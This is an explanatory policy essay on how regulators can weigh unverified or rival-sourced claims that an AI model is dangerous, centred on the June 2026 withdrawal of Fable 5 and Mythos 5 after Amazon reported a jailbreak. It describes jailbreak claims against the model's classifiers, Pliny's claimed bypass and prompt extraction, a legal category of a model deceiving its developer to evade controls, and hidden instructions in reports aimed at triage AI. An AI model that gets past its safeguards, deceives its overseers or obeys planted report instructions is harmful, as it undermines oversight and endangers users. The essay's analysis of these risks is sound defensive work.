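# How regulators should weigh unverified and rival-sourced claims that an AI model is dangerous

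## Who claims that a model is dangerous, and the Fable 5 case of June 2026

A danger claim is a statement to a regulator or the public that an AI model has a dangerous ability or that its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures a developer uses to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse some requests or filtering its answers. Governments hear danger claims from a developer's competitors, business partners, investors and employees, and from security companies, independent researchers, and people who mostly want attention. Often nobody in government has checked the claim when it arrives, and the claimant's money or reputation may depend on whether officials believe it.

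Officials who act on a false claim take a useful product away from its users, damage a company that did nothing wrong, and show its competitors how easily a false claim can get a product withdrawn. But if officials delay acting on a true claim, attackers may use the model's dangerous ability in the meantime. This trade-off is especially difficult in software security, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Withdrawing a model that is good at finding flaws therefore leaves some systems vulnerable that defenders would have repaired.

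In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to pull two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The government acted the day after a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Much of what happened is still disputed, including how much Amazon had shown.

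### Three claims that people run together

Someone who tells an official that a model "is dangerous" may mean that it has a dangerous ability, for example that it could break into computer systems if nothing stopped it. This was barely controversial for the Mythos models, since Anthropic made the claim itself. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2026) noted that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking skill.

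Or the speaker may mean that people can get past the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that does this. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. The distinction matters because narrow jailbreaks are so common. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and many AI security experts told Herrera and Nolan much the same about current models in general. A regulator therefore learns very little from the mere fact that someone has jailbroken a model.

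A regulator mostly needs to know whether the jailbreak gives attackers something they lacked. Specialists call this capability gain, or uplift, meaning what a user can do with the model's help beyond what other available tools already allow. Establishing uplift requires testing a weaker or already public model on the same task. If that model does the task just as well, the jailbreak may be real but add no danger.

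A developer may block harmless requests to make harmful ones less likely to get through. Anthropic does this on Fable 5 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model when a request looks like harmful hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent, expecting that a truly harmful request would then have to get through a wide buffer first. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets past the classifier may therefore still be within the margin, and get only help that any other model would have given. By Anthropic's account, this is what happened with Amazon's finding. Officials disagreed, and most of the dispute is about whether they should have accepted Anthropic's account.

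### What each kind of source stands to gain

An interested source is someone who gains or loses money, market share or reputation if others believe their claim. Almost everyone who claims that a model is dangerous is an interested source to some degree, though their interests differ.

Rivals have the most obvious motive to claim that a model is dangerous, because customers who lose one model will buy another. When Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic had just filed paperwork to list its shares, and Herrera and Nolan named OpenAI, SpaceX and Google as competitors pressing hard for the same business. The gain is less certain, though, because a strict precedent can also be applied to the company that supported it. By early July, OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was on hold while the company talked to the government every day about releasing it, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were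 revived* (2026).

Partners and investors normally lose money when a model is taken off sale, so their warnings sound credible. But they also have their own customers to protect and may want the government's goodwill. Security companies sell more protection when demonstrations frighten people. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to attack a machine with ransomware. He suggested that the government concentrate on "zero trust" security, which ThreatLocker sells. However, he was arguing against the controls on Anthropic, so not everyone who profits from fear of AI wants a ban.

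Independent researchers earn bounties, consulting work and professional standing from what they find, and they can lose that standing if they raise a false alarm. Current and former employees may have seen internal test results that no outsider has. Current employees can lose their jobs by speaking, though some insiders act out of a grievance as well as conscience. Publicity seekers only need people to notice the claim, and if it is later discredited, most of the audience has already moved on.

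The developer belongs on the list too. It has a reason to deny that its safeguards fail. Critics say it can also profit from advertising how powerful its model is. Herrera and Nolan recount that in October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

### From the release to the letter

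Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same model underneath. Fable 5 went to the general public with the heavy safeguards described above, and when its classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found that even the question "What is protein?" triggered this fallback. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that lets selected organisations use the model to defend their own software.

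Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On June 2, a week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement in which developers show new models to the government before releasing them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test.

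Trust between Anthropic and the administration was already low. Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over military uses of Claude, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Security officials were also uneasy about how many organisations had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved, one of them a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

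While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. This account, which two sources familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan, makes the warning look almost accidental. However, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. A regulator would want to know which account is true, because answering an official request is different from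 volunteering a complaint about another company's product.

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. Fox Business went further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies testing the release all found a workaround that opened the full hacking ability of Mythos. If six companies each broke the safeguards independently, that would be strong evidence. If five of them had only heard about Amazon's report and called to share their concern, officials still had one finding. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that it understood the government had received one potential jailbreak.

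eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that before acting, the White House had the NSA audit Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded users could indeed remove the guardrails. If so, the audit was quick, because the order came only about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent. The NSA already wanted the controls, if the Post is right.

On Friday, June 12, the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, an official told Axios. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Anthropic, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls, on a legal basis that one specialist called very shaky, and barred all foreign nationals from using either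 model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. A US official told Axios that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. By about 10 p.m., both models were offline for all users.

### The way back

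Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend. By the following Tuesday the talks had stalled and the controls were still in force. A US official told Axios that the company's first changes did not satisfy the NSA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and that the two agencies asked the engineers for more changes.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed under restriction, Fortune (2026) reported. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, though only for users the government had approved. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In his letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, Lutnick tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to look for security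 risks proactively and deal with them. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

The technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

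### Why Amazon is hard to classify

By June 2026 Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and sells access to Claude through its cloud business. It was also one of the first companies to use Mythos under Project Glasswing. Amazon stood to lose in all these roles from what followed, because Anthropic was about to go public and Amazon's cloud customers lost a product. A source that speaks against its own interest deserves somewhat more belief, and David Sacks relied on this reasoning when he called the unnamed informant a highly credible, trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government.

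But Amazon also builds and sells its own Nova AI models, and a customer who can't get Fable 5 may buy another model that Amazon sells. Amazon is also a large government contractor and has reasons to raise an alarm rather than be seen to have kept quiet. It has explained very little publicly. A spokesperson told several outlets that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

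A few facts count against the idea that Amazon set out to hurt a competitor. It went to Anthropic before it went to Washington. Herrera and Nolan's sources also say Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other labs. That would be a strange way to single out one company, though this account comes from Amazon's side. The reporters found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, but thought he almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration. Amazon's motive can't be known from the public evidence, and a regulator would be wrong to classify the company as only an investor or only a rival.

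### The officials' case

Sacks gave the fullest public version in a post on X on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer product from the unrestricted hacking ability of Mythos, and that Amodei had declined the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly claim that a bypass letting people operate the weapon was minor. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's quotation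 of a senior White House official who called the controls a "last resort".

There are good reasons for this view. Only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had declared too dangerous to release, and Amazon got past them within about two days. On June 12, officials could not know whether someone more determined could use the same approach to get more dangerous results, and the reassurance they were hearing came from the party with the most to lose. They also had a reply to the point that other models could do the same. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the bar that Mythos set. If bypassing the safeguards matters because of the abilities it could expose, it is no comfort that the first bypass produced little.

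Sacks's post is weaker as evidence of what was said on the calls. He presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his statement that Amodei refused is secondhand. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and had no details of what it was supposed to fix. Both sides could be describing the same conversation. According to Politico, as Nolan relays it, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and an official who wanted the model down within the hour might well hear that as a refusal. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei was reachable. One official said that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat. The company's side said that there was no retreat and that its executives were talking to the White House within 15 minutes.

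A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who runs the export-control bureau, gave a House committee a different basis for the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had relied on its own assessment of how risky it would be to let the model spread. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

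If Kessler is right, Amazon's interests hardly matter, because the government had verified the danger for itself. His testimony is consistent with the reported NSA audit and with a US official's statement to Axios that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention. But none of these accounts includes a result that outsiders could examine or makes clear which of the three claims the government tested. Testers can confirm in an afternoon that a jailbreak works, but to find out whether it gives attackers anything new, they need to compare the model with others, and no official has described doing so.

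Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported from a single source that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that nobody raised this in its talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was a real motive, Anthropic's responses that Friday did not address it, because tests of what Fable 5 will do for an ordinary user don't show who had access to Mythos.

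### Anthropic's case and the outside reviewer

Anthropic never denied that Amazon had found something. In its June 12 statement, the company called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and said it had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The company complained that the government's letter gave no specifics and that it had received only verbal evidence. It also argued that a rule of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing anything, which seems right if narrow jailbreaks are as common as everybody says.

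The company had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. She set up Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She said the researchers had used code whose flaws were already public or which they had planted themselves, and had tried it on Mythos and the older Opus as well as on Fable 5. She described the results as ordinary defensive work, and wrote on X, "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *It's not a jailbreak*).

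Her reading carries weight because of who she is and because she saw the document, but Anthropic chose her. She has said that the company is not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) reproduces. That answers the objection that she was paid for her view, but she was still neither the government's choice nor a neutral one. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her may have made matters worse. Her politics have no bearing on what Amazon's researchers found, but they had some bearing on whether officials would listen, which is a practical reason for both sides to agree on a reviewer in advance.

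Moussouris also went further than Anthropic in playing down the finding, which the company later classed as a jailbreak, though a minor one. Kahn pointed out that an attacker could use the same process to spot weaknesses. Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about a fix, judging by the classifier that Anthropic built in under three weeks. But she seems to have been right about the harm to defenders, since programmers doing ordinary work now run into more refusals.

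About 100 security professionals, at companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do reviews like the one in Amazon's report. The signers know the field and were drawing on daily use when they described what rival models can do. But Luta Security's own post says they hadn't read Amazon's report, so their signatures add little to the one opinion of it from someone who had.

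The most useful evidence came last, when the controls ended and Anthropic published the results of testing other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstrated exploit, which was its most alarming item. Taken at face value, these results show no capability gain in what Amazon's researchers actually obtained from Fable 5.

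Anthropic ran those tests itself, on models it selected, and published a summary. It had a strong interest in this result. But the claim is easy to check, the company named the models, and Amazon, which knew what its researchers had done, was among the partners that reviewed the evidence with it. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that anybody could remove the guardrails, though this too is Anthropic's account of the agency's view. The tests can't establish how much further the technique might have gone if others had used it. Anthropic says that it exposed nothing unique to Mythos, and the officials who feared otherwise have not published anything to the contrary.

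The public evidence indicates that Mythos had a dangerous ability, which Anthropic had announced, and that the jailbreak of Fable 5 was real but narrow. There is no public evidence of a capability gain, and there is some decent evidence against one from an interested party. The government may have more evidence than it has released. Whether a narrower measure would have covered the risk in the meantime is a separate question.

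### The claim that went nowhere

That same week, a hacker known online as Pliny the Liberator, who has a following for jailbreaking AI models, also claimed that Fable 5's safeguards had failed. Soon after the release, Pliny posted on X that the model was "liberated", along with screenshots and what Pliny presented as the model's hidden instructions. As stated, this claim was broader than Amazon's, since it covered chemistry and explosives as well as hacking.

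Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that Pliny had overcome the model's own tendency to refuse, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. It also said that some of the outputs in the screenshots did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest was general information available in public sources. Anthropic had likewise responded to Amazon that its finding gave nobody anything new, and in both cases the company was judging its own product.

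No outlet reported any government action over Pliny's posts. Pliny depends on attention and made the claim publicly, while Amazon's chief executive took a written report privately to the treasury secretary. These differences between the messengers are sensible reasons to look at Amazon's claim first, but they don't show which finding was more dangerous. The government may not have ignored Pliny entirely. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says that reports from Amazon "and another cybersecurity researcher" had alarmed the administration, but doesn't name the researcher.

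## What a report must contain and how to handle a flood of them

Amazon's claim about Fable 5 reached the government quickly because the company's chief executive could speak to the treasury secretary the same day. Most people who think they have found a dangerous model can't do that and must use a formal channel. Several such channels exist in late 2026, but none was designed mainly for reports of dangerous models.

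### Where someone can file a claim today

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to run a mechanism through which developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident". The office takes these reports confidentially through an online portal, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Each report must include the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

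Most danger claims would fail on those grounds. Three of the four kinds of incident in the act require harm to have already happened, such as injuries after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A user who has only jailbroken a model has seen none of these. The office is also required to review what developers send ("shall"), but reviewing what the public sends is optional ("may").

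Outsiders can't yet tell whether anyone has used the portal, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office doesn't owe its first anonymised summary until 2027. The best-known allegation under SB 53 isn't much evidence about the portal either. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's published framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A developer can violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, but that failure isn't a critical safety incident, and only the state's Attorney General can sue over it. The claim was also unusually easy to check, since anyone could compare OpenAI's framework with what it published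 about the model.

In the European Union, the channel for a complaint depends on which rule the company is thought to have broken. Anyone can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act about an AI system that the European Commission's AI Office supervises directly, such as one built by the developer of the underlying model. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, points out that they don't seem to need legal standing, so a company could use Article 85 against its competitors. But the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. A claim that one of the most advanced models has failing safeguards would usually fall under these articles, because they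 require companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of such models.

Article 89 provides a separate channel for complaints about infringements of Articles 53 to 55, but only for "downstream providers", which are companies that build an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires such a company to explain why it qualifies, give reasons and enough information to assess the alleged infringement, and sign the form. Independent researchers therefore can't use the channel, and neither can rival developers unless they also build on the model.

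People without access to that channel can try to persuade the AI Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts established in June 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that under Article 90 the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must include the relevant facts, a justification and contact details for the model's provider. A majority of the panel's members must vote for it, which means 31 experts if all the seats are full. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. This process is a sensible way to filter claims, but it is slow when a claim is urgent.

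The AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on a first test of enforcement. Because the office keeps complaints confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether a complaint prompted either step.

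The clearinghouse in the US executive order of June 2, 2026 has limited relevance to claims that an AI model is dangerous. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives it the job of coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities, validating them and getting them patched. It could accept the software flaws that Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5, but it has no mandate to judge whether Fable 5 should have helped find them. The order's voluntary testing arrangement doesn't fill this gap, because only developers can submit models.

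The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. The public couldn't use it when the law firm McDonald Hopkins published its note on the launch, *Gold Eagle Initiative*. The administration had not named an agency to run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, the experts Geller (2026) interviewed thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the clearinghouse to help somewhat in deciding what to patch first.

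People can also report dangers directly to developers. SB 53 requires each frontier developer to publish a way for people to contact it, and some developers pay for findings. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of particular safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. These programmes reach the people who can fix the problem, but the developer decides which findings qualify, and OpenAI's required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. An official who receives a claim should ask whether the person making it has signed one.

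### A minimum report

None of these channels collects everything an official needs, so a regulator should have its own form. The best starting point is the AI flaw report that Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It is modeled on the standard flaw reports used in software security and has fields for the system version, session identifiers, times, and the flaw's description, severity and frequency. The paper also recommends sending reports to every affected developer, because a flaw in one model often turns up in others. A regulator needs to add fields for results on comparison models and the reporter's financial interests, which matter less to a developer fixing its own product.

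The report should start with the exact model and version and how the reporter reached it, whether through the developer's app, its programming interface or another company's cloud. Fable 5 hands blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so a reporter may sincerely attribute to Fable 5 something that the older model wrote. The same confusion is common in ordinary software. According to *Agents vs. agents*, from the software company Elastic, about half of the company's attempts to reproduce flaws reported by outsiders don't confirm the finding, often because the reporter had tested an old, unpatched version.

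Dates and times matter because developers change safeguards without renaming the model. A Fable 5 transcript from June 10 predates the new classifier that Anthropic added before the relaunch, while one from July 10 was produced with the classifier in place. Without the date, a tester who can't reproduce the result won't know whether the claim was false or the developer has since fixed the problem.

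The transcripts should be complete, including earlier turns of the conversation, any standing instructions and the settings. They should also include request identifiers, the codes that a provider's servers attach to each exchange, so that a regulator can ask the developer for its own log of the exchange and compare the two. The comparison will expose a reporter who invented an answer or a developer who wrongly denies that its model gave one. Officials should ask early, because this works only while the developer keeps its logs. Under agreements with some business customers, it keeps none. If the reporter ran a downloadable model on their own machine, there are no provider logs, so the reporter should identify the exact file and give enough detail for someone else to repeat the run.

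Reporters should say how many attempts they made, including failures. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so if each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. A low success rate may still matter, since attackers can automate their attempts, but hundreds of failures also give the developer more chances to notice and close the account.

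A report also needs results from at least one comparison model, preferably a public one from another developer, to show whether the model adds any capability. Elastic applies much the same test to ordinary flaws, asking who the realistic attacker is and whether the flaw gives them "something they don't already possess". For a claim in California, the reporter should also try an ordinary web search, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model.

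An official should also know who else has heard the claim and when, which shows whether the developer has had time to respond and whether publication is imminent. It also helps officials count their sources correctly, which was a problem in the case of the six companies that reportedly raised concerns about Fable 5. AI has made counting sources harder. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), an account from the bug bounty platform HackerOne, explains that several researchers often run AI scanning tools on the same code and submit the same flaw. Five matching reports may therefore come from five people who used the same tool.

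Finally, the reporter should disclose any financial interest, including investments, employment, consulting, bets on the developer's share price and competing products. Neither California nor the EU lists this among the things a reporter must supply. A regulator shouldn't reject a claim because the reporter has a financial interest, but it needs to know about that interest to decide which parts of the claim to check independently. It should also ask early, because an interest that comes out later can discredit even a true claim.

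This is a lot to ask of someone with an urgent warning, and an employee with a real concern may have no transcripts. So the form should accept an incomplete report, as long as the reporter says what is missing and why.

Screenshots can't replace any of this. Anyone can change the text on a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot of the result. Even an authentic screenshot usually shows one answer and leaves out the earlier conversation, in which the user may have told the model what to write. It also leaves out failed attempts and often doesn't show which model answered, a point on which Anthropic disputed Pliny's images. Screenshots may also give an automated reviewer too little text to work with. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often misjudged bug reports that relied mainly on screenshots or video. A screenshot is still enough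 reason to ask for the transcript.

### What happened to curl

Regulators have little experience of sorting large numbers of danger claims, but bug bounty programmes have done it for years. The clearest record comes from curl, a free data-transfer program used in a vast number of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published the project's confirmation rate, the share of reports that turn out to be true. The rate was once above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025. Stenberg closed the bounty on February 1, 2026. By April the rate was back at 15 to 16%, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when they had already arrived more than twice as fast as in earlier years.

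Payment alone can't have caused the fall, because curl had also paid for reports in the years when 15% of them were good. AI tools had made it possible to write a convincing-looking report with almost no effort, and the bounty gave people a reason to send it without checking.

The recovery is harder to explain, because several things changed within about two months. The payments stopped, the project left HackerOne and came back in March, and the AI tools improved. Ending the payments probably drove away some people who were only hoping for a reward, but it should also have reduced the number of reports, which instead rose. Better tools would explain both the higher volume and the higher quality. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and they are unlikely to have all changed their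 payments at the same time.

Elastic's experience suggests that offering money still affects the reports an organisation receives. Elastic, which runs a bounty programme, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and a smaller proportion of them were useful. Its products have many features that an outsider can mistake for flaws, so it is only loosely comparable with curl. Even so, a regulator that paid for reports, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for tips, should expect more bad ones as well as more good ones.

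The time needed to find one true report is the time spent on each report divided by the confirmation rate. At four hours a report, finding a true one takes 80 hours when 5% of reports are true, and about 27 hours when 15% are. Four hours is plausible for curl, where Stenberg has said that three or four people look at each report. Elastic estimates that a typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes, which would mean 10 to 20 hours per true report at 5%. A danger claim is likely to take much longer, since someone has to repeat the test and run comparison models. If that took a 40-hour week, finding one true claim would take 800 hours at a 5% confirmation rate.

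A flood of reports is still a problem when more of them are valid. Checking a hundred reports takes 400 hours and, if 5% are valid, turns up five flaws. Checking two hundred takes 800 hours and, if 15% are valid, turns up thirty. The time is much better spent in the second case, but somebody has to find twice as many hours and then fix six times as many flaws. Stenberg expected the growing backlog to overload maintainers further, and warned that attackers could use the same tools to find the flaws before the projects had fixed them.

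### Invented and inflated reports

Some bad reports contain invented evidence. In 2025 curl received one that described a crash in a function that didn't exist in curl and included what looked like output from a debugging tool. It is often impossible to tell whether the reporter lied or trusted a chatbot, and the same hours are lost either way. Other reporters copy existing work. Zheng and colleagues show a HackerOne report, rated critical, that reviewers closed as spam because it reused a demonstration someone had already published. In a danger claim, request identifiers would expose most inventions of this kind, and a search of earlier reports would expose most copies.

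Exaggeration is harder to catch, because the underlying flaw may be real. Elastic found that the biggest source of wrong decisions, by people and by AI, was accepting the reporter's description of the problem. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of its automated system adopted the report's language without checking it. In response, Elastic had a separate AI reviewer score the severity before seeing the first analysis, then look for signs that the first analysis had copied the reporter's rating. A regulator could do something similar with two officials. One could remove the headline, the claimed severity and the reporter's name, and the other could write down what the transcripts show before reading the rest.

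### Filters and the true reports they drop

HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In response, it began requiring people to verify their identity before submitting to a programme that pays, and it gave companies more control over the thresholds a reporter must meet. Lee writes that the ratio of good reports to bad ones is improving, but several changes happened together and the figures don't isolate the effect of identity checks. The checks make it harder for one person to return under new names after a series of bad reports, but they may also deter someone who can't safely give a name. HackerOne kept its unpaid disclosure programmes open to everyone, and the EU has a separate anonymous tool for people with a professional connection to a provider. A regulator that checks identity needs a similar exception.

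Reputation scores reward people whose earlier reports were good. On HackerOne, a reporter gains seven points for a report that leads to a fix and loses ten for spam. The scores are useful, but reviewers can rely on them too much. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports that had received different verdicts. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs and the worse result in 25%, and the two had equal scores in the rest. Among reports that the researchers' own model rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from reporters with a high reputation and 31% of the others.

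Part of this gap may be deserved. Experienced reporters may attach better evidence that a comparison of the text misses, and similar flaws can matter more on one website than on another. In the researchers' example, the two reports concerned different companies' sites, and the reviewers rejected one because an attacker couldn't change anything sensitive on that site. But a newcomer with a true report still seems to face a higher bar. Danger claims may well come from people who have never filed one before, so reputation is better used to decide which reports to read first than which to leave unread.

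Automated triage is now cheap enough for any agency. Elastic's system costs about $2 a report. It analyzes each report in eight stages, challenges that analysis separately, and then reproduces some of the findings on isolated machines. It rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage, though a person makes the final decision on every report. In a test on 764 old reports, it matched the decisions of Elastic's engineers 85% of the time.

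The agreement figure may make Elastic's system sound better than it is. In a programme where 15% of reports are real, as at curl, a system that rejected every report would also be right 85% of the time. Elastic's system certainly does more than that, but the figure doesn't show how many true reports it would have rejected. Elastic didn't discover that the system was too strict about one common class of web flaw until it moved from a sample of 300 reports to its full archive of over 3,300. The system also requires stronger evidence for types of report that have rarely proved true. That saves time on familiar mistakes, but a new kind of danger may look like one of them, or have no track record at all.

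Other AI reviewers make the opposite mistake and accept too many invalid reports. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, nearly 2,000 HackerOne reports with no guidance, it recognised only 28% of the invalid ones. For one type of flaw, showing it similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections, raised the share of invalid reports it recognised from 29% to 86% without making it reject more valid ones. The researchers used only public reports, most of them valid, so the results may not carry over to a flood of mostly bad ones. But they suggest that a regulator should record why it rejects each claim, because it can later use those reasons to train both its staff and its software.

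Several good filters in a row can still lose many true reports. If three filters each pass 95% of true reports and make their mistakes independently, together they lose about one in seven. Elastic's system already works in sequence with another filter, since it receives only the reports that HackerOne's own AI has let through. HackerOne's AI agents now process close to half of all its reports and close clear duplicates and spam, but a reporter who comments on an automatic closure gets a human review. A regulator should offer the same review and also have staff read a random sample of the reports its filters reject. If they read 100 of 1,000 rejected reports and find two that were true, the filters have probably rejected about 20 true reports in total, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate.

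A report can also manipulate the AI that reads it. Elastic thinks the most likely attack on its system is a report containing hidden instructions to that AI. An honest jailbreak report may also contain text that could manipulate the AI, because the reporter has to include the words that made a model misbehave. Elastic doesn't let its AI send messages or close reports on its own, so a manipulated analysis still has to get past a person. A regulator that uses AI to read jailbreak reports needs at least the same restriction.

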